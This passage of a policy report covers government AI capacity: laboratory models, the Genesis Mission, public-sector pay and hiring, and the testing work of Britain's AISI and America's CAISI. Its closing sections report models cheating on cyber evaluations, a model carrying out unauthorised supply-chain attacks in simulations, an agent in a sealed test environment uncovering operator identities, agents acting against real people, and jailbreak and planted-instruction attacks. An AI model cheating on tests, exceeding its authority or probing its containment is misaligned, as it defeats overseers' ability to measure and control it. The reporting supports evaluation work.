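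The budget and purpose probably mattered more. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), a presentation by an Argonne scientist, describes AuroraGPT as an internal project funded from the laboratory's discretionary research money. Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview* presents a series of models, each larger or trained on more data than the last, from which the laboratory should also learn how to design the next one. The trillion parameters may have been the final goal of that series more than a promise about the first model. Either way, Argonne was running a research project on a supercomputer that it shares with other scientists, while the companies' businesses depended on their next model.

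### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger effort, the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Energy Department leads it, using all 17 of its national laboratories. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who used to work on government machines, quotes the order as calling for a platform "to train scientific foundation models", meaning general models that scientists can adapt to many tasks. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies were taking part, and the White House put total funding at more than $5 billion (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). That is about a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026 alone, and the money also has to pay for research awards, datasets and facilities.

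Much of the AI in the Genesis Mission comes from companies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the partners. Google DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 laboratories early access to its science models, according to PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science*. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reported that one of the main features of the new platform the department showed in July 2026 was a "Model Access Gateway", which lets researchers choose a frontier model and start work without a separate purchase. The laboratories built the parts around the models, including datasets, scientific tools and a single sign-on for all the institutions, which took months of technical and administrative work.

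The laboratories develop some models of their own. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon*, Argonne leads a consortium of that name, whose teams from laboratories, universities and companies build specialised models for science and engineering. But most of the research awards are small. FedScoop counted 278 in July, worth $250 million in total, an average of about $900,000.

Genesis-Science-1, which the department announced that month as the first in a series of open-weight models for science, is the clearest sign of how the department sees its own strengths. Its partner is Arcee AI, a small American start-up. Under the plan Arcee AI (2026) published, the company finds the computing power, prepares the training data, trains the model and releases it. Laboratory scientists supply research materials, choose realistic tasks, design tests and judge the results. The tasks include repairing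 old scientific code and rescuing a half-finished simulation. The laboratories have decades of research material and people who can tell whether an answer is right, which no AI company can easily match.

The most likely reason the Energy Department gave the training itself to Arcee, a start-up, is experience. Arcee had recently taken a large model through the whole process and had solved a fault that stopped the model from improving partway through training. The laboratories had not published anything comparable. Money and chips don't seem to explain the choice. Arcee trained its own largest model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 33 days for about $20 million, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. That is a small sum for the department, which owns some of the largest supercomputers in the world. Those machines have other users and often other makes of chip, and the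 administration likes to work with industry, which may also have influenced the decision.

Arcee is not at the frontier either. Its model scored 76.3 on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 89.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The companies' unreleased models are further ahead. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one such model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The three withdrawn preprints had a sign error. The same month Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which refuted a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input. None of the public models described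 here has produced comparable results, so a laboratory scientist who wants the best available model has to get it from a company.

### The argument for public AI

Some people think this dependence is dangerous and that the government should build its own AI. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, argued for this in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. The paper uses "public AI" to mean computing centres, data and models that the government owns and operates, along with strict regulation of the private industry. Lockwood quotes the paper at length in a point-by-point reply.

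The paper mainly warns that a company could withhold a critical service from the government because its leaders disagree with a policy, and cites Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine as an example. It also argues that officials who build AI themselves would be better at judging what contractors offer, and that serious safety research requires the government to have its own frontier models. The paper argues that it would be better for public servants in a classified facility to be the first to discover any dangerous abilities in a model, and that "mission-driven staff" would cost less than contractors.

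Lockwood finds the last claim absurd. "You can't go down to the local Walmart and just buy AI expertise," he writes. He thinks the government will keep losing staff to companies unless it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. He considers culture as much of an obstacle as pay. Agencies decide slowly, by consensus, and employees who do little can stay for life, which demoralises ambitious colleagues. A budget dispute in Congress can also shut everything down for weeks, whereas a company would never leave a building full of expensive chips idle for that long.

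Lockwood also doubts the laboratories' technical ability. He would love to see one of the government's top ten supercomputers finish training a trillion-parameter model, and he suggests that the laboratories tend to stop early and publish a paper instead. AuroraGPT's published models are small, which supports his view. Apertus is a partial counterexample, because a public team completed a long training run on a top-ten machine, but the machine was Swiss and the model was a fourteenth of the size Lockwood has in mind.

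Lockwood's argument is weaker where he treats company partnerships as sufficient. He asks when a major technology firm has ever withheld a critical product from the government over politics, and suggests that no successful company would. That is a prediction, and the Vanderbilt paper asks what the government could do if it turned out wrong. Being able to train a good model, even one a year or two behind the best, would give the government a fallback and some staff who understand how the work is done. A project on the scale of Apertus might be enough, and it would cost a tiny fraction of what the leading companies spend.

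The public sector faces three separate obstacles to matching the frontier: a shortage of money, different purposes and a lack of experience. Congress could supply the money. Purpose is also a political choice. The Energy Department's laboratories exist for science and nuclear weapons, and Genesis has focused on applying models to research instead of building the largest one. Experience is harder to get, because engineers learn to run a hundred thousand chips by doing it, and so far almost all the people who have done it work for companies.

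## Pay and hiring: government schemes against company offers

A government that wants people who have worked on the largest training runs has to hire or borrow them from companies, usually for less than they earn now. Its own rules on recruitment, secrecy and shareholdings also exclude many people who would accept the lower pay.

### Britain's technical allowance

UK AISI is part of the British civil service, where a standard salary would attract few experienced AI researchers. It therefore pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical allowance" that can be almost as large. The figures below come from *Misuse Red Team*, a UK AISI job advert that closed on 30 September 2026, for researchers who attack the safeguards on frontier models to find weaknesses.

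| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

A recruit at the bottom of Level 3 gets a base salary of £39,850 and an allowance of £25,150, for a total of £65,000. AISI also makes a pension contribution of 28.97%, but only on the base salary, so it pays in £11,545 a year instead of the £18,831 it would pay on the full £65,000. The whole package comes to £76,545. At Level 7, where the allowance is nearly half of total pay, excluding it cuts the contribution from about £42,000 to about £21,600. AISI can therefore advertise a competitive salary for less than an ordinary pay rise would cost, but the employee gets a smaller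 pension.

Under this arrangement, base salary can rise without raising total salary. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert that closed in June 2026, offered the same total salary at every level as in September, but a lower base. At Level 3 the base was £37,150. By September it had risen by £2,700 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount, so a new recruit got the same salary as in June and about £780 more in pension contributions. If AISI treated its existing staff in the same way, the rise did not increase their take-home pay.

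Most people also can't expect to be paid at the top of the scale. The June post was for specialised research on whether models hide their reasoning from the people testing them, but AISI expected to fill it at Level 4, or possibly at Level 5 for an exceptional candidate.

Hiring speed was a separate problem. British civil servants normally have to win their jobs in fair and open competition, a rule the Civil Service Commission enforces. The law allows exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). AISI's parent department argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it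 needed.

The Commission responded with "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition, provided the role was of an agreed type and the candidates passed technical and behavioural interviews. AISI had to report regularly on how it used them. The pilot went well enough for the Commission to raise the number of exceptions AISI could make and offer the same arrangement to other organisations. As a safeguard, the Commission publishes every exception it approves above a certain grade.

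It's hard to tell how much faster AISI's hiring became. The Commission's account gives no hiring times, and it quotes AISI's Jade Leung and the Commission's chief executive, who both had reason to praise the arrangement. AISI's September advert still listed six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, although candidates might skip some of them. But the regulator helped AISI hire specialists instead of only policing its hiring, and American agencies have found that kind of help harder to get.

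### Salaries at the testing bodies and the companies

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base salaries at four kinds of employer, converted to US dollars. The technical salaries for the two government bodies are for senior roles.

| Employer | Technical roles | Policy and legal roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–$175,000 | $49,000–$74,000 (policy), $58,000–$101,000 (legal) |
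| METR | $200,000–$340,000 | not given |
| Leading companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, with some above $724,000 | $199,000–$290,000 |

These figures are not strictly comparable. The company salaries come from Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, and cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, mostly in London, Dublin and Munich. The EU figures come from official salary grades. They leave out allowances, and EU staff pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax, so the Brussels jobs pay somewhat better than they appear to. METR is based in California, where technical salaries are higher than in Europe.

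Even with these schemes, government pay remains far below what companies offer. The best-paid engineer at the EU AI Office earns less than half the bottom of the companies' pay range. AISI's best-paid engineer earns less than METR's lowest-paid one.

METR is the most instructive case because it pays far more than either government body despite being a nonprofit with about 30 staff and no product to sell. A public institute with a decent budget could presumably do the same if its pay rules allowed it, and AISI's allowance is a partial attempt. The allowance is only for technical staff, and a policy specialist at AISI can start on slightly less than one in Brussels.

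The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025 against a target of 140, so unfilled posts are not its main problem. But the 125 include lawyers, economists and administrators, and are spread over six units. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance staff numbers across member states have delayed appointments, including some leadership posts. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI companies wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone.

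### Company shares

The company salaries above all exclude shares, which are often the larger part of an offer. Companies usually grant restricted stock units, each of which becomes a share, or "vests", once the employee has stayed for a set time. For example, an engineer with a salary of $300,000 and units worth $1.2 million that vest evenly over four years earns $600,000 a year. Leaving for a government job after two years would mean giving up $600,000 in unvested units and taking a lower salary.

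If the company's value rises, the loss can be much greater. Anthropic's stock market listing could make early employees worth more than $100 million, according to IBTimes UK. Shares can also raise the pay of security staff. The chief security officer of a large company can earn $1 million to $4 million a year, depending on shares, a recruiter said in *Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times from November 2026. A better government salary scale could match METR's pay, but no government can offer anything like a share in a company whose value may multiply.

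### What American agencies are allowed to pay

Most American federal staff are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each. The top base salary was about $163,000 in 2025, with additional pay in expensive cities. An agency that needs to pay an exceptional person more can apply for critical position pay, which Congress created in 1990.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel policy for the federal government, made it easier for agencies to offer higher pay for critical jobs. Under the rules its director describes in *Final Regulations for Critical Position Pay Authority* (Kupor, 2026), an agency can now request a salary of up to $253,100 without proving "exceptional circumstances". OPM's director can approve a higher salary without asking the President. The agency must still show that the job is critical, that the candidate is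 exceptionally well qualified and that it could not recruit the person for less. The law allows only 800 such posts across the government, but agencies have rarely used them.

The largest use of this authority so far is for deal-making staff. The White House memorandum *Approving Critical Position Pay Authority for National Security Investment Workforce* (29 May 2026) approved up to 400 posts at up to $400,000 a year. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) explains that these are for investment, engineering, financial and legal specialists who will arrange deals in industries such as critical minerals. If agencies fill them all, only 400 posts remain for everyone else, including AI researchers. Still, the memorandum shows that $400,000 is legally and politically possible when the White House wants a skill badly enough. An office such as CAISI could make a similar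 case, since Kupor lists senior cyber executives and leaders of advanced research among the suitable candidates.

The Department of Homeland Security has had its own scheme since November 2021, the Cybersecurity Talent Management System, which sets pay by skills instead of grade. When it opened, the usual maximum was $255,800, the same as the Vice President's salary.

These ceilings are higher than the government's reputation suggests. A salary of $253,100 is within METR's range and just above the bottom of what companies pay in Europe. The government could probably afford competitive salaries alone for hundreds of specialists, although LawAI thinks they would be too expensive for federal budgets. Three hundred people at $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, about 3% of what the government has put into the Genesis Mission. Compensating them for the company shares they gave up could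 multiply that cost several times. LawAI has a stronger argument that current pay ceilings would probably prevent the government from keeping so many specialists at competitive salaries.

On 26 August 2026, the day OPM's more generous rules took effect, President Trump told Congress that most civilian employees would get no pay rise in 2027. MeriTalk's *Trump Freezes 2027 Civilian Federal Pay, Carves Out Law Enforcement Increase* reported that base pay would otherwise have gone up by 3.1% and the additions for local costs by an average of 20.6%. Presidents routinely block the local increase, which comes from a formula meant to bring federal pay closer to pay for similar jobs outside government. Trump said the freeze would not harm recruitment. That may be nearly true for AI specialists, because a few per cent makes little difference to the large gap between government pay and company offers.

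### The US Tech Force

The Trump administration's main attempt to recruit technologists is the US Tech Force, which it launched in December 2025. Recruits serve for two years, mostly at General Schedule grades 13 and 14, on salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, according to Fortune (2025). Partner companies, including Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and xAI, provide training and have promised to consider recruits for jobs afterwards. Some of the companies also send experienced engineering managers, who take leave to become full-time federal employees and can then return to their companies.

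OPM planned a first Tech Force cohort of about 1,000. By early June 2026 it had hired roughly 200 people for more than 20 agencies, and the first technologist from a partner company had just started. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* reports that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and that the US Digital Corps, another programme for young technologists, had 70 in its 2024 group. The Tech Force was therefore about the size of its predecessor, the Talent Surge, and much smaller than planned.

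Around 322,000 federal employees left between January and November 2025, according to Nextgov's *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). Most were not technologists, but a few hundred recruits on two-year terms may not replace those who were.

The Tech Force is also a poor fit for frontier AI. It mainly recruits people early in their careers, whom agencies have long struggled to attract, to modernise government software. In June Trump ordered OPM to use it to recruit more cyber security specialists. Capable young programmers can do a lot of good in a department with old systems, but an institute that tests AI needs people who already know how frontier models behave.

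### How an agency could borrow a company's engineer

Agencies can also bring in company staff temporarily. For example, CAISI might want an Anthropic researcher for six months after someone steals a model's weights. LawAI examined the legal ways to do this in an emergency and found a drawback to each.

The most generous scheme is an exchange under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. An outside organisation lends an employee to an agency for up to two years, extendable once by up to two more. The two sides agree on who pays, and the lender can keep paying the whole salary, so an agency might get a highly paid expert for free. But only universities, nonprofits, government-sponsored research centres and similar bodies can take part. The scheme excludes for-profit firms, even public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, which have a legal duty to consider more than profit. CAISI could therefore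 borrow someone from METR but not the Anthropic researcher. The paperwork usually takes three to six months. The lender can end the loan at any time, and would have most reason to in a crisis, when it needed its expert back.

CAISI could instead appoint the researcher as an expert or consultant, regardless of who employs them. But regulations forbid consultants to do what the agency's regular employees already do or to fill in when it is short of staff. CAISI's regular employees test models, so its lawyers might well object to a consultant doing the same. The researcher could take a government salary of up to about $163,000, the top General Schedule base rate, or waive it and stay on Anthropic's payroll. Agencies have made little use of unpaid experts and consultants. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had nine in the 2021 financial year and two in each of the previous two years.

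Schedule A is a collection of exceptions to normal competitive hiring, and most of them would let the researcher do CAISI's ordinary work. The exception for a "critical hiring need" is probably the fastest. Appointments under it last 30 days, and the agency can extend them once by another 30. Another exception covers university teachers for up to 130 working days a year. A third allows exchanges with industry for up to four years, but the agency has to set up a programme first. The agency has to pay Schedule A recruits itself, on the General Schedule. The main advantage of Schedule A is that OPM can add exceptions without asking Congress, so the government could create one for AI emergencies fairly quickly.

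CAISI could also pay a company for the work and leave the researcher on the company's staff. Under normal purchasing rules, choosing a supplier can take up to two years, by which time the technology may be out of date. Congress has let some departments sign more flexible agreements for research and prototypes, but not the Commerce Department, of which CAISI is part. CAISI cannot contract out all of its expertise, because contractors may not make decisions on the government's behalf and the agency needs staff who can check their advice and come up with alternatives.

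Even with a perfect legal route for hiring, agencies would still have trouble choosing the right people. LawAI's interviewees described federal hiring teams as short of staff and unfamiliar with AI. These teams often rely on degrees to judge applicants, but some excellent AI researchers don't have advanced degrees. Once hired, a new employee may wait a few weeks for a building pass, a computer and access to files. Agencies also hire separately, so in an emergency several could compete for the same person.

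### Clearances and citizenship

Much of the most interesting government work requires a security clearance. A Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly held intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and former colleagues. Each one costs the government more than $5,000. An employee who already has a clearance can still wait weeks or months when moving to another agency, because agencies don't always accept one another's checks.

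Some agencies grant interim clearances after a first look at the paperwork, which can save several months, but others restrict interim staff so heavily that they can do little useful work. Drug use is another obstacle. Some agencies disregard use from several years ago, while others tolerate almost none, even though most American states have legalised marijuana in some form. LawAI thinks these rules put off a lot of people in Silicon Valley. Applicants who are honest about past drug use can't easily predict whether they will be cleared, and may not apply.

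The citizenship requirement excludes still more people, though the government can sometimes give non-citizens limited access. In 2022, non-citizens received 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American institutions awarded. A company can assign any of them to its most sensitive project as soon as it trusts them.

AISI's recruits need a criminal record check and the basic clearance for government staff, and it strongly prefers people who would be eligible for a counter-terrorist check. Only some posts require a higher clearance, and AISI can sometimes hire people of any nationality. It can therefore choose from many more candidates than an American agency can for classified work, but it still depends on colleagues with higher clearances when a test involves state secrets.

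Because hiring and vetting experts is slow, LawAI proposes that an agency do both in advance, leave the experts in their normal jobs and call them up from a reserve when it needs them.

### Shares and conflicts of interest

Owning company shares can also limit the work an AI researcher may do in government. American criminal law forbids officials from taking part personally and substantially in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The Office of Government Ethics counts restricted stock units as a financial interest from the day an employee receives them, even before they vest. A researcher with units in Anthropic could therefore break the law by judging whether one of Anthropic's models was safe to release, and possibly by judging a rival's model.

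The rule makes sense because a favourable safety test could be worth billions to a company, and a tester with equity in the company would get a small part of that. But selling that equity is a lot to ask of somebody who is coming for a few months, and employees can't sell stock units that have not vested.

People who serve for no more than 130 days a year can become "special government employees", who face looser rules. For example, unlike most federal employees, they can keep collecting their company salary. It is still a crime for them to take part in government matters that affect their own finances.

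The Tech Force's two-year terms are too long for that status, so managers from its partner companies needed another solution. In a March 2026 opinion reported by MeriTalk, the Justice Department concluded that people joining the government may in some circumstances keep unvested stock units and other deferred pay from their old employer. It also warned against ethics rules that create "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to recruiting qualified people. OPM has since extended the arrangement to the people it is hiring to make investment deals.

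This removes one of the largest costs of working in government for a time, and it probably matters more than any of the new pay ceilings. Critics worry about divided loyalties, and *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that even Kupor would not rule out conflicts of interest. The danger depends heavily on the job. An engineer who keeps Microsoft stock units can probably rebuild a benefits website without much trouble, but should not be testing Microsoft's models. The opinion therefore helps least at an office like CAISI, where nearly all the outsiders with the most useful experience have a stake in the companies whose models it tests.

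### Pay for military hackers

Many of the American government's hackers are soldiers, sailors and airmen in Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks foreign ones. The armed forces give them monthly incentive pay on top of their salary because companies would like to hire them. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay, a single scheme to replace those of the individual services. It rewards basic, senior and master levels of skill in five jobs, including network analyst and cyberspace operator, and pays extra for special duties.

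Under the scheme, soldiers with basic skills, who were still learning, stood to lose as much as $1,000 a month, while a small group of masters would gain up to $3,500 a month, according to NDTV's *Team Trump Faces Backlash After US Hackers Face $1,000 Monthly Pay Cut*, a Bloomberg report from October 2026. The Army's cyber commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, wrote to other leaders about how to answer a soldier whose incentive had fallen from $1,000 to nothing. He suggested mentioning financial assistance programmes and extra duties that would earn more.

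The Pentagon has put off cuts to cyber pay for a year. *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo dated 1 October, the day the new scheme began. Until 30 September 2027, troops who qualify for the new scheme can receive the old or new incentive, whichever is higher. Those in other jobs stay on the old one. The Pentagon said that more than 21% of the Cyber Mission Force, Cyber Command's main body of operators, had earned higher qualifications since June and would get a rise, but it wouldn't give a full breakdown.

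Paying the most for mastery makes sense because the best hackers are the hardest to replace and the most likely to get outside offers. But if people leave in their third or fourth year, before they reach that level, because their pay has dropped by $12,000, the Pentagon will have fewer masters later. General military pay will rise by 5% to 7% in January 2027, which will offset part of the cut.

### Staff moving in both directions

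The best-known loss of staff was at CISA, which lost roughly a third of its workforce, about 1,000 people, in 2025 after the Trump administration cut jobs and offered payments to employees who resigned. CISA had access to Homeland Security's higher pay scale, but that does not help much when the government wants people to leave. The loss is therefore weak evidence that company salaries draw staff away, and much better evidence that government jobs have become less secure.

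Former intelligence officers are moving to AI companies because the companies have become targets for foreign spies and want people who know how spies work. Reuters found that most counter-intelligence jobs at AI firms pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. *एआई कंपनियों में जासूसों की बढ़ी मांग* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, cites figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic hired 9 people for such work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. Some of them may not have come from an intelligence agency.

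Some very senior officials have made the same move. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024, so he has a stake in one side when he speaks about what the government can and can't do. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Advisers and board members know whom to hire and contact, though they don't do the technical work.

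In this one field, companies are paying heavily for skills that people mostly learn in government. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that there were not enough experienced people to meet demand. This supports the view that the government still trains the best spy-catchers, though they may not stay in its employment.

Fewer people move from companies to government, and most of them are AI researchers. AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They accepted much lower salaries, so other things must have mattered more to them than pay.

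### Why some people accept less

Geoffrey Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*, gives a fuller explanation than most. Irving led research teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind before moving to AISI in April 2024, and is now its chief scientist. One reason for the move was that AI safety work was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. Irving believed that most people at the companies meant well but the market pushed them to put speed before caution, and that governments could help them agree to be more careful.

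The other reason was a shortage of people. Irving thought every area of AI safety had too few, but that the shortage was worst in technical work close to policy, particularly among senior researchers. He therefore expected one more expert to achieve more at AISI than on a company's safety team. He asked many people for advice, and all but one agreed.

Irving also had a more personal reason for moving to AISI. Safety research at a company helps that company build better models sooner. He thought the benefits of the research usually outweighed this, but it made him uncomfortable day to day, and he describes the move as a relief.

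AISI published this essay to attract recruits, so it leaves out anyone who tried government and regretted it. Irving had also spent years at well-paying companies and could probably afford the change better than a 25-year-old with a student loan. The argument about scarcity is still sound, because one more researcher makes a bigger difference at an institute with a hundred technical staff than at a company with hundreds of safety researchers. It gets stronger as the gap in numbers between companies and governments grows.

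Access also attracts people to government work, and some would take a considerable pay cut for it. An engineer at OpenAI can study OpenAI's unreleased models but not Anthropic's. AISI promises its staff access to several companies' models before release, and the June advert mentioned records of these models' reasoning, which rival companies would very much like to see. An intelligence agency can offer state secrets and the legal right to break into foreign computers, which an ordinary company can't.

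Job security once helped make up for lower government salaries, but it has lost much of its value. Hundreds of thousands of American federal employees have left in a year. In Britain, the kind of exceptions to open competition that AISI uses are meant for fixed-term appointments. A generous pension is worth less to someone who expects to stay for three years, and even less when nearly half of their pay doesn't count towards the contribution.

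Governments therefore have to recruit mainly on mission, which appeals to some specialists much more than others. It attracts people who worry about what AI might do, which is why AISI can recruit safety researchers from the best companies in the world. It is much less effective with engineers who just want to build the largest models, because no government has a frontier model for them to work on.

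## Two government testing institutes: Britain's AISI and America's CAISI

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test frontier models for the government. Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model or to act on the results. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and that June the Trump administration renamed the American one CAISI. By late 2026 the two institutes had very different resources.

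| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | Probably about 30 |
| Yearly funding | £66 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Head in November 2026 | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, directors | Arvind Raman, acting director |

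Britain's AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each of the last three financial years, and a government technology fund has lent it another $10 million, spread over two years. AISI's annual funding is nearly six times CAISI's if the loan is counted and between eight and nine times if it is not. The loan therefore explains most of the difference between two press reports. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's in July 2026, and ABC News reported in November that CAISI's allocation was about an eighth of AISI's budget.

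The gap is likely to widen. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. Even so, it has little money by the industry's standards. OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 come to about $88 million every 15 hours.

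AISI's leadership has changed too, though the institute kept publishing throughout. Adam Beaumont, the former GCHQ official, became interim director in September 2025. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell were signing letters as directors.

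### How a test before release works

A test begins when a company, under a voluntary agreement, gives the institute access to a model before its public release. If the testers want to measure how well the model can hack, the company also switches off the safeguards around it, because a refusal to write an attack doesn't show whether the model could have written one. In a separate exercise, the testers leave the safeguards on and try to get past them.

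The simplest cyber tests are "capture the flag" challenges. The tester hides a piece of text in a system with a known flaw, and the model proves that it broke in by returning the text. A cyber range is a more demanding test, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack step by step. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines and has 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

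Software around the model lets it run commands and choose the next ones based on the results. The testers run the attack ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and record how far the model gets and how often it finishes. A modest improvement in the model's reliability at each step can sharply raise the completion rate. If each of the 32 steps were equally hard, a model with a 93% chance of completing each step would finish about one attempt in ten, and a model with a 98.4% chance would finish about six in ten.

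AISI found that raising the token limit also changes which tasks a model can solve and how fast the field appears to be advancing. Some models also cheat. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the institute's researchers had found cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations by July 2026. Testers therefore have to read the records of what a model did, and AISI has written software to help them.

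The simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one. Nobody defends it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers have deliberately left a way through. A completed run shows that a model could attack a small, badly defended company once somebody had let it into the network, but not that it could break into a bank.

After testing, the institute reports its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. The developer then includes some of the findings in the system card, a document it publishes with the model to describe the model's tests and risks. The institute may also publish its own account.

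### What AISI has produced

AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, when it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) says the report presents two years of test results, which show that models' abilities in cyber security, biology, chemistry and software engineering grew rapidly and that safeguards improved.

AISI's cyber estimates soon went out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete was doubling every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models marked a new, faster trend.

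Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete the range "The Last Ones" from start to finish, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. GPT-5.5 was the second. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

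The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI attributes the trend to general improvements in programming and working independently, which increasingly produce hacking ability as a by-product. If AISI is right, a model can become good at hacking even if its developer doesn't train it for that, so every strong new model needs a cyber test.

Attacks on safeguards are probably AISI's best work. In 2025 its testers worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on the protections meant to stop people from using models to make biological weapons, and found dozens of weaknesses. Some were new universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's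 for Mythos and Fable, a related model for general use, each list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a government team can add something to the companies' own testing. The companies have far more safety researchers, who know their own models far better than any outsider does, yet AISI still found weaknesses worth publishing. But AISI was attacking safeguards, which is easier than building them, so its record is little evidence of whether its staff could build better ones.

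The same system cards list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. That may understate its work, since the companies decide whom to credit and CAISI may report its results to officials privately. But AISI also had more people to look for weaknesses and has published much more about its methods.

AISI's software has been taken up more widely than its findings. Inspect, which AISI released for free in April 2024, handles the routine parts of an evaluation. It gives a model its tasks and tools, records what happens and scores the answers. Governments, companies and universities use it, and CAISI ran some of its tests of a Chinese model with an agent that comes with Inspect.

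AISI has also published findings that a company might have preferred to omit. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that the real targets will later install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It has been fairly open about its own mistakes too. In April it described how an AI agent inside one of its supposedly sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of its research. In July agents in another AISI test acted against real people and organisations. AISI has a better record of designing hard tests than of containing the models that take them.

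### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed public work is on Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to evaluate them and publish the results. Many of these models have open weights, so CAISI can run them on rented machines without asking the developer.

The first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard tests. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an outsider. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce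 Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report makes clear that "American AI dominates".

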